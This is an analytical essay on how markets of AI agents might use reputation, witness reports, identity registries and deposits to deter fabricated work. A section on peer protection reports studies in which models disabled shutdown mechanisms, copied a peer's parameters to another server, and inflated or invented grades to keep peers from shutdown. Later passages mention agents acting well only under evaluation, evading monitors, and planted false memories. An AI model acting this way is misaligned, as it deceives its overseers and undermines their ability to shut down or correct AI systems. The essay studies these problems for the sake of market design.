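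The rule also penalizes honest victims as if they were slanderers. If the seller serves this buyer well but really did cheat B 20 times, B's honest report fails the test by the same margin as a false one would, and B loses standing as a witness. The exception for trusted witnesses helps, since the buyer can still believe a surprising report from an agent whose earlier reports matched the buyer's own experience. A patient liar can exploit the same exception by reporting accurately until it is trusted enough for its slander to be believed.

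*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that measures judges against human experts. It uses a separate model for each combination of judge, type of task and quality being scored to predict whether the judge's score will be close to an expert's. A buyer could use such a system to trust a witness's reports on one kind of work and discount them on another, but someone would have to pay experts for the scores that train it.

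### An honest agent that others disbelieve

*Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes simulations of agents that judge each other largely by plausibility. The agents are simpler programs than language models, and they talk only about how honest each of them is. A listener looks for signs of lying and considers how well a statement fits what it already believes.

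In 100 runs with a very honest agent, a fairly honest one and a frequent liar, the others often came to see the most honest agent as quite dishonest. Its statements differed so much from the group's beliefs that listeners took them for lies. The researchers call this the Cassandra syndrome.

In other runs, the liar lied in every message and flattered its listeners, and they reliably came to regard it as an honest friend. Flattery worked best on the less honest agents, which praised the liar to others in return. Boasting to highly respected agents was riskier but often gave the liar a very high reputation, because those agents' credibility made the boast more believable.

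The simulated agents could not check a delivery or look up a fact, so a market record based on checked work should be less vulnerable. The rule that Li and colleagues use has such a basis in the agent's own judgements. A newcomer has not yet made any judgements, so it is in much the same position as the simulated agents.

### Paying for reports that match

A platform can also pay witnesses so that honesty is their better choice, even if the platform never learns the truth. In the simplest version, from Jurca and Faltings, a broker pays for a report about an agent only if it matches the next report about the same agent. If agents tend to behave consistently, a truthful report is more likely to match than a false one. This incentive lasts as long as fewer than half of the reports are false and no witnesses collude.

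Simple matching can break down when cheating is rare. If 5% of sellers in the report job fabricate everything and the rest are always honest, slightly more than half of failed checks are false alarms. A buyer that has just seen a failure should then expect the next buyer's report to pass 61% of the time, so it is more likely to be paid if it falsely reports a success.

Jurca deals with this by setting a different payment for each answer. In his example, Alice hires a plumber whose work costs 1. She and the platform both believe that 80% of plumbers are good, and that good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Before the job, Alice therefore sees a 75% chance of good work.

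Her own experience changes what she expects another client to report. After good work, the chance that the other client also gets good work rises to 87%. After bad work, it falls to 39%. The platform pays Alice 0.082 if both clients report good work, 0.085 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. (Jurca's table prints these two amounts the other way round, but only this order meets his conditions.) If the other client is honest, Alice can expect these payments:

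| What Alice saw | Payment if she reports good work | Payment if she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × 0.082 = 0.071 | 0.13 × 0.085 = 0.011 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × 0.082 = 0.032 | 0.61 × 0.085 = 0.052 |

After good work, the client earns 0.06 more by reporting honestly than by lying, which matches what Jurca assumes she could gain by criticizing a good plumber to keep him cheap and available. After bad work, she earns 0.02 more by reporting honestly, which matches her assumed gain from praising a bad plumber to make his rivals look worse. An honest client receives 0.066 on average, or 6.6% of the price of the job.

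The same payments also reward an agreed lie. If the two clients agree always to report good work, each collects 0.082, and if they agree always to report bad work, each collects 0.085. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement alone, because a report that doesn't match earns nothing. Agreed lying is an equilibrium, as honesty is, and it pays more. Jurca proves that any scheme of this kind, with two possible answers and one report for comparison, has a lying equilibrium that pays better than honesty.

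Colluding buyers in the report job would also save money, since they could report a success without spending 10 on a check. Agents that run on the same model might even settle on the same answer without communicating.

Comparing each report with several others can make collusion harder if some witnesses remain honest. But no payment scheme can prevent collusion if all the witnesses take part and share their earnings, which is possible when one party runs them all under different names.

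Paying for agreement also assumes that a seller treats its customers alike. Jurca and Faltings (2007) explain in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* that when a seller chooses how much effort to make for each customer, one's experience may not predict the next one's. A dishonest seller could work properly for buyers that are likely to report it and fabricate for the others.

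One proposal lets a seller admit a failure and refund the customer before being rated. If the seller claims success and the customer disagrees, the seller's reputation suffers and the customer pays a small fine. A customer that keeps complaining despite the fine can build a reputation for honest reporting, and the seller is then better off serving it properly.

The fine also discourages honest complaints, so a customer with no good alternative may tolerate some bad service in silence. The scheme depends on sellers finding out about their own failures. A delivery company eventually learns that it lost a parcel, but an agent that confused two firms with similar names may sincerely insist that its report is correct.

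### Reviews that protect a peer

A witness may also be lenient without any payment or agreement. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz placed models, which they call critics, in situations where doing their job honestly would cause another AI agent to be shut down.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes the grading tasks. In one, the critic summarised and graded a year of financial results for which the peer was responsible. The results showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which triggered a shutdown. In another, the critic marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. Nobody asked the critic to protect the peer, but it saw a record that rated their past working relationship at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

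*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested protected peers in some way, even uncooperative ones, and did so more for good collaborators. The highest rates were for sabotage rather than reviews. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's parameters to another server in up to 97%. Models also inflated their peers' scores to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused the task and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

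The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that critics tilted their evaluations towards peers, generally more so for better collaborators, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When a human employee facing dismissal replaced the peer, the four models tested showed no significant difference in behaviour. This makes a general reluctance to cause harm a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems.

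Knowing the consequences can affect a judge's verdicts even without a past relationship. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. They changed only one sentence in the instructions, which described what the scores would lead to. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers when it was told of no consequences, 26.0% when low scores meant retraining, 30.8% when they meant permanent shutdown, and 23.3% when high scores meant release to millions of users.

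Mercy can't fully explain this pattern, since the threat of shutdown produced the smallest drop. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made models avoid conflict. Each rate comes from about 150 answers, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the judges became more lenient or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in R1's written reasoning, so an operator reading it would probably have missed the bias.

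R1's reports on these answers were weak evidence even without the extra sentence. It flagged 9.4% of good answers as unsafe, and its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 24 points, or 15 points when high scores meant release. Both gaps are far below the 60 points needed to deter a seller in the report job.

Neither study shows that agents in a market inflate their ratings of sellers. The critics in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study were colleagues who lost nothing by being lenient, whereas a buyer that paid for a fabricated report has lost money. A bad rating also usually means that a seller gets less work, not that it is shut down. But the results suggest that long-standing customers could rate sellers too leniently, and that a platform shouldn't tell a judge what will happen to the agent it is judging. A buyer could have the rating done by a separate agent that knows neither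 the seller nor the consequences.

There is also evidence that models can judge others accurately. In *Context Over Content*, one of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 96% of openly harmful answers and 10% of good ones when there was no mention of consequences. Li and colleagues tested their reputation rule on groups answering multiple-choice questions, in which some agents had instructions to mislead the others. A group of three misleading agents and two truthful ones answered 83% of the questions correctly with the rule and 33% without it. The agents could hardly have done so well without identifying most of the misleading peers.

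This evidence is indirect because it measures the group's answers, not the accuracy of agents' reports about each other. The researchers removed the whole rule at once, so the result doesn't show how much discounting witnesses contributed. The agents could also judge the answers partly from their own knowledge, which a buyer of an unfamiliar report often can't do.

### What a useful report contains

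Other agents can't check a score that comes without evidence. Suppose a buyer wants to report the market study that wrongly listed a supplier as holding a safety certificate. A useful report would include the study and the register entry that contradicts it. It would also include what the buyer ordered, what it paid and the delivery date, which matters because the certificate may have expired since then. It would describe how the buyer checked the claim, because a direct search of the register deserves more weight than a model's impression that the text looked invented.

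The report should also include the seller's answer. The seller may reply that it looked up the supplier a week before the certificate expired, and the buyer can then check the date. If the seller gives no answer or changes its story, other buyers can take that into account.

If a witness includes evidence with its report, another buyer can repeat the check instead of relying on the witness. A second score without evidence may add nothing, because both witnesses may have copied the same faulty source. Evidence also makes slander harder, because the liar has to forge a document that others may compare with the original.

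*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of a judge's error. An agent correctly identified the main violation in a text, a sentence about the term and renewal of an agreement, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray piece of punctuation. Readers can see the mistake from the judge's explanation, but if they had seen only the word "fail", they would have blamed the agent.

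A platform's report form should ask for the evidence and reasoning before the score. When the score comes first, a model gives a number and then writes reasons to justify it.

Full reports take more work than scores, and they help competitors even more because they reveal what a buyer is ordering and from whom. A platform that demands full reports may therefore receive fewer of them. One compromise is for the buyer to publish its verdict, its method of checking and the seller's answer, and to release the underlying documents only if someone disputes the report.

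## Whether a reputation stays attached to the same agent

Even a well-documented complaint hurts a seller only as long as the seller keeps using the name in the complaint. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. This is hard for a person, who can be recognized by face and would have to leave their workplace and acquaintances, but an operator can restart the same agent under another name within seconds.

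In the report job with payment in advance, a seller that failed a check lost its future profit from the buyer. If it can come back under a new name and get the same work, it loses no more than the price of that name. Honesty therefore pays only if a new name costs at least 75 (60 / 0.8), the same as the future profit that deterred the seller before. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, the price has to be 80, and an honest seller then spends an average of 4 per job replacing names that it lost by mistake. (These and the later results for the report job come from the example's invented figures.)

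A price of 75 would not deter fraud on a job ten times larger, for which the name would have to cost 750. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a good and well-established record attracts more business, which gives the seller more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. The gain from a single fraud grows with the amount of business the seller handles, while the direct cost of starting again stays fixed.

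A seller that cheats after a long run of honest work may prefer to keep its record. The seller that did 20 small honest jobs before one large fraud still had an unweighted score of 0.91, while a newcomer scores 0.5. A seller has reason to whitewash once its score falls below a newcomer's. In a market where new names are free, buyers will therefore rarely see a score far below 0.5, and a seller with no history may have just abandoned a bad one.

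### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

If a market treats newcomers as well as sellers with good records, a cheat can escape punishment by rejoining under a new name. The market can therefore punish cheats only as harshly as it treats newcomers. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations.

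Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Their proof covers a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose new sellers in the report job are paid 25 instead of 100 for their first report. A seller that fails a check then has to do its next job at the newcomer's price, which costs it the required 75. An honest newcomer loses 35 on its first report and comes out ahead only after its second, so an honest newcomer that expects only one job will stay away.

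Spreading the same discount over two jobs, at 62.50 each, would not deter fabrication. A newcomer caught on its first job would have to repeat only one discounted job, so its expected loss would be 30, less than it would gain by fabricating.

Dues can also arise without any convention, because cheats use up names faster than honest sellers do. Suppose that 10 of 100 sellers always fabricate and change their names whenever they fail a check. The other 90 are honest, and after each round of jobs 2% of them leave and are replaced by new honest sellers. Each round then brings about eight new names from cheats and fewer than two from honest newcomers, so about 82% of new names belong to cheats. A buyer should stop ordering from new names at the normal price once 56% of them belong to cheats, even if it pays only for work that passes a check. Honest newcomers would therefore have to offer a discount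 or a guarantee to get any work.

### One party with many names

When names are easy to create, one party can also run many that appear independent, which is called a Sybil attack. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) draws on two formal results about such attacks. In 2002, Douceur showed that an attacker can always create more identities unless a central authority limits them. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric, nontrivial reputation function is proof against Sybil attacks.

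A symmetric function calculates scores only from the pattern of who rated whom, ignoring their names. A liar can defeat it by copying the pattern. If the best-rated seller has 20 satisfied customers who also have good ratings, the liar can invent 20 customers, have them rate each other in the same way, and put itself in the seller's place. The function must then give the liar the same score as the seller.

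A buyer can avoid this trap by counting only ratings that connect to agents it already has reason to trust. Ratings from invented customers then don't count unless a trusted agent vouches for one of those customers. A buyer new to the market doesn't know any such agents, so it needs someone else's list of trusted reviewers.

### ERC-8004, an open registry in use

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for keeping agents' names and records on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It has three registries:

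- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file describing it.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
- The Validation Registry provides for independent checks of an agent's work.

An owner can transfer the token, so a seller could buy a good record instead of earning one. Gatta and colleagues note that the registry provides only a "protocol identity" (a lasting name on the ledger), not an "economic identity" (a party that bears the consequences of what the agent does).

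An early version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required each agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, and acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible. In the deployed version, any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, but an owner can still rate the agent from a new wallet.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three.

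| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
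| Median fee for one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The Sybil figures are less certain than the others because an exchange or a platform can fund the wallets of many unrelated people, and Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source. But other evidence also suggests that much of the feedback doesn't come from real customers. The largest groups moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type the researchers could link to agents' services, though some of the rest may have paid in other ways.

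Fake reviews could move scores because the registry's own summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, the median agent would need only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. In the report job, 20 invented good reports lifted a fabricator's score from 0.23 to 0.60. Posting 20 reports on Base would cost about five cents in fees.

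Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone lost money as a result, and little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base had received payments of $0.70.

Honest agents have a different problem because their records don't carry over from one system to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer's post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an agent with a separate name and score on each of three blockchains and no record connecting them.

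Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting each reviewer's influence, treating wallets with the same funder as one party, and tying each review to a settled payment. A settled payment doesn't prove that a review is independent, because a seller can buy from itself through a second wallet and get the money back, minus fees. It would be better to make influence cost more as the sums at stake grow. A buyer can also limit how much it risks on the basis of a score. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision can put any amount at risk, because the registry sets no limit.

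### The case against giving agents reputations

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is the wrong tool for agents built on language models, even if new names are hard to get. They list eight conditions that they consider necessary for any reputation system, and identify four features of these agents that break those conditions.

First, an agent consists of replaceable parts: a model, instructions, tools, memory and the software that connects them. An operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name.

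A prompt can also change an agent's persona, and the persona can drift in a long conversation. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.

An AI agent's memory can be separated from the model it runs on. Using a model doesn't change its parameters, so the agent keeps any lesson from a penalty only in the current conversation or in stored notes. An operator can delete those notes, and Hu and colleagues cite an attack in which outsiders planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate.

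Finally, an agent is easy to copy, so deleting an offender achieves little if an identical one can start up at once.

| Condition for reputation | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Unstable persona, replaceable parts |
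| Repeated dealings | The same parties meet again | Unstable persona, replaceable parts |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or hear of it reliably | Unstable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The agent and its community both remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts enough to change conduct | Detachable memory, easy copying |
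| Social learning | Others learn from seeing an offender punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

They conclude from this that an agent's score will mislead buyers into trusting highly rated agents with more important work, and will draw blame away from the operators whom a regulator could act against. They propose constraining and monitoring agents in advance, instead of rating and punishing them afterwards.

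### How well the premises hold

Some uses of a reputation require only some of the eight conditions. A record helps a buyer predict a seller's conduct if the seller is still the same agent, behaves consistently and leaves visible results. Only deterrence also requires social learning and sensitivity to sanctions.

The conditions are also matters of degree. Hu and colleagues write that Friedman and Resnick proved cooperation "collapses" when new names are free. But Friedman and Resnick say that a large degree of cooperation can still emerge if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. They argue that free names make reputation wasteful, not that they make it impossible.

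The premise about replaceable parts is the strongest of the four. Mittal raised the same worry about providers that swap the model behind an unchanged listing, and buyers usually can't tell when this happens. Hu and colleagues give no figure for how often operators make changes large enough to make an agent's record unreliable, which would have to be measured.

Models' personas do shift, but the effect on paid work is less clear. Some of the evidence comes from role play and from therapy-style or philosophical conversations, which differ from writing a commissioned market study. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deceive did so quite consistently in new tasks, so a model with a fixed configuration can behave predictably, whether well or badly.

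Hu and colleagues add that an agent may behave well under evaluation and badly in use, which would make its record misleading rather than just noisy. This risk is greatest when the record comes from tests the agent can recognise. If the record comes from random checks of paid work, an agent can't easily behave well only when it is being checked, although a dishonest agent can still patiently build up a good record before cheating.

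The merchants that Yang and colleagues tested lied less after a note about lost sales, but the change lasted only if the note stayed in their memory.

Because agents are easy to copy, one with a bad reputation can easily switch to a new name. Copying a trusted agent doesn't by itself transfer its good reputation, though. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a trusted agent's behaviour and runs the copy under another name. The copy benefits from seeming familiar, but a buyer that looks up the copy's name would find no record.

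### Penalising the operator instead

An operator can be hurt by lost sales, remember them and change its agent. Operators therefore meet many of the conditions for reputation to work that agents do not, so buyers could attach the reputation to the operator.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents in longer chains, because the person at the end will take the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, there is nobody to blame, because the agent was created by other agents or was abandoned while still running. They report that agents controlling their own funds already exist on blockchains.

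A buyer can refuse to hire an agent that has no known operator, or treat it as a newcomer every time. It can also hold the seller it hired responsible for any work the seller passed on, as a builder is responsible for the work of subcontractors. Operators that hide behind a new shell company each time are harder to deal with, because changing companies can let them escape a bad reputation just as changing names can.

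Their reply to the example of corporations supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues say reputation works on companies, even though companies have no bodies, because shareholders, executives and employees suffer the consequences. An operator's owners and staff also suffer when its agents lose business. For cases where control has passed to the AI, Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. They object that it restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable to its reputation. A buyer who wants compensation may not need the agent itself to be accountable.

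A similar argument is that reviews in online shops work because manufacturers are liable for defects and don't change their products without notice. More consistent AI models would help only with unstable personas. Models that learn continually from experience would remember better but change their behaviour more often.

Hu and colleagues also consider RepuNet, the system in which agents cooperated far more once they had reputations. They attribute its success to persistent names, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. If they are right, similar success in a market depends on those conditions, and a market with known operators can provide at least some of them.

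### Tying a name to a configuration

Another reply is to attach the record to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues include this in their own alternative. A cryptographic proof would show that the configuration had not changed, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the record.

The main difficulty, called the granularity problem, is deciding how much an agent must change before its reputation resets. An agent that stores notes after each job changes every time it works. If every change reset its reputation, no agent with a memory could build one. If only a new model did, an operator could make an honest agent dishonest by rewriting its instructions, and the agent would keep its good reputation.

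A seller with 20 good deliveries scores 0.95 under the beta formula. A full reset after a software update would return its score to 0.5, while halving the weight of its old record would lower it only to 0.92. Partial resets like this protect honest sellers that update often, but they also give a dishonest replacement almost all of the old agent's standing, so buyers would need to check the first few deliveries after any change.

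Even a perfect proof of an agent's configuration doesn't prove that it behaves well. An attacker can mislead an unchanged agent with a doctored input, or the agent may have been dishonest from the start.

### Whether constraints in advance still require trust

Besides tying names to configurations, Hu and colleagues propose comparing each agent's actions with its declared specification in real time, and automatically restricting, isolating or shutting down any agent that departs from it. They call this a reframing rather than a finished design, and leave several problems open. For example, agents may learn to evade the monitoring, and insurers lack the data to price the risks.

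Some constraints work even on a seller with no name or history. One is the report job's usual rule, under which the buyer pays nothing for work that fails a check, but it requires the buyer to check 80% of jobs.

Monitoring requires more trust, because someone has to write the specification, run the monitor and have the power to stop the agent. A buyer has to know who that is and whether the monitor has been reliable, so the buyer relies on the monitor's reputation. An agent that the monitor shuts down can also return under a new name unless someone controls entry. The proposal therefore moves the need for reputation to a smaller number of long-lived organisations, which should be easier to hold to account than thousands of disposable agents.

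Monitors also make mistakes. One with the report job's false-alarm rate would interrupt one honest job in twenty. A monitor that only compares actions with a specification may miss a lie, because an agent can invent a safety certificate without using a forbidden tool or exceeding its budget.

### What an identity check proves

Several schemes now aim to show who stands behind an agent. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent's name to an internet domain. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents ANS as a set of draft specifications. A name such as "v1.0.0.payments.example.com" contains a version number and the domain. A peer can use certificates and a public log to confirm that the registration is current and that the agent holds the matching key.

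Under ANS, an impostor can't easily pass as an agent at a well-known company's domain. The version number could help buyers keep a separate record for each version, if operators change the number whenever they change the agent. But domains are cheap, and an owner can create any number of names under one, so buyers should attach a bad record to the whole domain. Agent Name Service says that applications must still decide what a peer may do.

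"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes them as establishing an agent's identity, authorisations and permissions. A shop could use one to confirm that a customer had authorised an agent to spend up to a certain sum. One company, Billions, gives agents an identifier to which others can attach public attestations. The builder of an agent can attest to having built it, but an attestation about the agent's honesty is a witness's report and has the usual weaknesses of one.

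In May 2026, NTT Docomo Business, a Japanese telecommunications company, began testing a registry of this kind. Mynavi News reports that the registry uses digital credentials to verify an agent's developer and operator, the country where it runs, its policy on reusing data, and its authority to make payments or access data. The company says the registry does not directly guarantee the agent's behaviour.

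All of these schemes have that limit. In the market study with the false safety certificate, the buyer could have learned from an identity check where to send a complaint, and perhaps whom to sue, but not that the certificate was missing. Knowing the operator makes a seller's past conduct more useful as evidence and a penalty harder to escape, but someone still has to check the work and record the result.

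### The costs to privacy and to newcomers

An identity can last without being tied to a real name. Moore (2018) distinguishes a durable identity, which stays stable within one setting, from a real name. Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly blame online misconduct on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online identity. Nobody has to give a name, because attending shows that there is one person for each identity.

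A market for agents could adapt the idea by having a trusted body privately verify each operator and give it one lasting pseudonym. All the operator's agents would share that pseudonym's record. Buyers would see the record without learning who the operator was, and the body would reveal the name only in a serious dispute. The body's list of operators' names would be a target for theft, and an operator it wrongly rejected would have no other body to apply to. It would also need to check who owns each company, because one owner could easily set up several companies to get several pseudonyms.

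If every review on a public blockchain had to cite a payment as proof of a real dealing, competitors could see who bought from whom, and when. A private body could avoid this by confirming the payment and publishing only that it took place.

Rules against Sybils can also hurt honest newcomers that share a source. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If those addresses belong to separate users, a rule that counts all agents from one source as a single party could lump thousands of users together.

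If each operator can have only one name, cheats can't return as newcomers, and buyers have less reason to demand dues. A deposit could also replace dues, since an honest newcomer gets it back. But under a one-name rule, an honest seller can't escape an unfair record by starting again. Markets with stricter naming rules therefore have a greater need for a way to correct bad entries or let later good conduct outweigh them.

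## Deposits, earnest money and escrow

A deposit is money that an agent or its operator puts up in advance and forfeits if it fails in a specified way. It offers some protection against a seller that has no record and may never return, because the seller has money at stake in the current deal. But someone still has to establish whether the seller failed, and an unreliable check makes the deposit unfair.

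### What people put up, and how they lose it

Human practices differ in who pays, what triggers the loss and who receives the money.

| Practice | Who puts up the money | What triggers the loss | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest money in a house purchase | The buyer | Withdrawing for a reason the contract doesn't allow | The seller |
| Tenant's deposit | The tenant | Damage or unpaid rent | The landlord |
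| Performance bond | A surety company, for a fee from the builder | The builder fails to finish as agreed | The client |
| Escrow | The buyer, who pays the price to a third party | The seller fails to deliver | The buyer, as a refund |
| Warranty | Nobody in advance; the seller makes a promise | A defect appears within a set time | The buyer, as a repair or refund |

Earnest money secures a promise to complete a deal, but it doesn't guarantee that what the parties say is true. Suppose the buyer's agent in the report job might cancel after the seller has done the work. Earnest money of 60 would cover the seller's costs. It would not stop the buyer's agent from inventing a cheaper rival quote to bring the price down, because the agent would then complete the purchase and lose nothing. To discourage lying, the contract has to make the agent forfeit money for making a false statement.

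Escrow stops a seller from taking the money and disappearing, but a seller caught fabricating its work loses only the payment. The report job's usual rule has the same effect, so it requires checks on 80% of jobs.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements across industries by who bears the remaining risk. In construction, the surety company bears it. In financial markets, traders post margin and a clearing house covers losses beyond that margin.

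### Deposits as hostages

In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) calls this kind of security a "hostage" that supports exchange. He distinguishes credible commitments, reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage before the other. Both occur mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that is hard to reverse. For example, a retailer that installs an ordering system compatible with only one supplier has given that supplier a hostage, because the system loses much of its value if they stop trading.

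A cash deposit serves the same purpose without the equipment, and both sides can give one. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft protocol for contracts between agents, has the buyer put the price in escrow with a third party while the seller posts a bond.

A deposit deters sellers that could do honest work but might cheat, and it screens out sellers that expect to forfeit it. If the forfeited money goes to the victim, it also compensates for part of the damage.

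Deposits screen out only sellers that know their own weaknesses. An operator that wrongly believes its agent can review contracts will post the deposit as confidently as one whose agent can.

### The deposit for the report job

Suppose that a seller that fails a check loses both the payment of 100 and a deposit *B*, and that the buyer checks a share *c* of jobs. (The results for the report job in this section are again calculated from its invented figures.) An honest seller earns, on average,

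40 − *cf*(100 + *B*),

and one that fabricates earns

100 − *cd*(100 + *B*).

Honest work pays at least as well when the extra expected loss from fabricating covers the 60 that it saves:

*B* ≥ 60 / (*c*(*d* − *f*)) − 100.

If the buyer checks 20% of jobs, the seller must have 60 / (0.2 × 0.75) = 400 at risk. The payment covers 100 of that, so the deposit must be 300.

| Share of jobs checked | Smallest deposit | Chance that an honest seller fails a check on one job |
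|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 4% |
| 50% | 60 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 300 | 1% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 7,900 | 0.05% |

In every row, an honest seller loses an average of 4 per job to false alarms. When checks are rarer and deposits are larger, these losses happen less often, but each one is larger.

A deposit of 300 deters a seller that could do the work from fabricating it, but does not drive away a seller that can only fabricate. That seller still earns an average of 36 per job, because it gets away with 84% of its fabrications. The deposit has to exceed 100 / (0.2 × 0.8) − 100 = 525 to make its business unprofitable. An honest seller would then lose about 6 per job to false alarms instead of 4.

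A seller can also offer a larger deposit than the buyer demands. Each extra 100 of deposit costs an honest seller an average of 1 per job and a fabricator an average of 16, so the offer is good evidence of honesty if the seller understands the odds of losing the deposit.

Screening works better if a seller can turn down a job without penalty. Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, a design for a market with deposits, calculates when an agent should attempt a task it might fail. Let success be worth *r*, failure cost *L* and declining bring *u*. The agent should attempt the task only if its chance of success exceeds

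(*L* + *u*) / (*r* + *L*).

With Zhao's scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.08, the threshold is 42.5%. If declining is penalized as much as failing, the threshold drops to zero and the agent might as well guess. In Zhao's simulation, treating refusals as failures raised the number of jobs needed to reduce confident fabricators to 5% of the traffic from 172 to 492.

### When no deposit is large enough

Now suppose the check is weak, failing 30% of fabricated reports and 20% of honest ones. If the buyer still checks 20% of jobs, the seller must have 60 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 3,000 at risk, which means a deposit of 2,900. An honest seller has a 4% chance of losing the 3,000 on each job. Its expected loss of 120 exceeds its profit of 40, so it leaves the market. A smaller deposit might keep it there, but fabricating would then pay better than honest work.

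The general condition follows from the formula for the deposit. At the smallest deposit that deters cheating, an honest seller's expected loss is 60*f* / (*d* − *f*). It stays only if that is no more than its profit of 40, so

*d* / *f* ≥ 1 + 60 / 40 = 2.5.

For other jobs, the seller's gain from cheating replaces the 60, and its profit from honest work replaces the 40. The condition doesn't depend on the checking rate, so a buyer can't make a failing check meet it by checking more often or demanding more money.

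The condition also becomes stricter as competition lowers prices. At a price of 70, the seller's honest profit is only 10 while its gain from cheating is still 60, so the ratio has to be at least 7.

The report job's check passes easily, with a ratio of 16. The listeners in the Werewolf games had a ratio of only 1.3, which is too low for any deposit to depend on their suspicions.

A deposit makes some mediocre checks usable. DeepSeek-R1's safety verdicts were too unreliable to deter a seller that could lose only its payment, but the model rarely flagged good answers, and it flagged bad ones about 3.5 times as often. If it judged reports equally well, a deposit of about 1,170 would deter fabrication when 20% of reports are checked. However, an honest seller would lose an average of about 24 of its profit of 40 to mistaken flags.

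The errors of a lie detector matter in the same way. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 could catch 40% of lies and flag 10% of honest statements, a ratio of 4, or it could catch 65% and flag 35%, a ratio of only 1.9. A buyer that plans to take deposits based on a detector's results should therefore set it to flag fewer statements, even though it will miss more lies.

### Risk, idle money and honest mistakes

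The formula assumes a risk-neutral seller, one that cares only about its average earnings. An operator whose whole capital is 400 could be ruined by one false alarm, so it may want a higher price or refuse the job. Risk aversion also deters cheating, but a nearly bankrupt operator has little left to lose and may take the risk.

The formula also leaves out the cost of tying up money. With a deposit of 300, an honest seller would lose the rest of its profit if this cost reached 12% of the deposit per job. That is unlikely for a one-day job but possible if the buyer has a year to complain.

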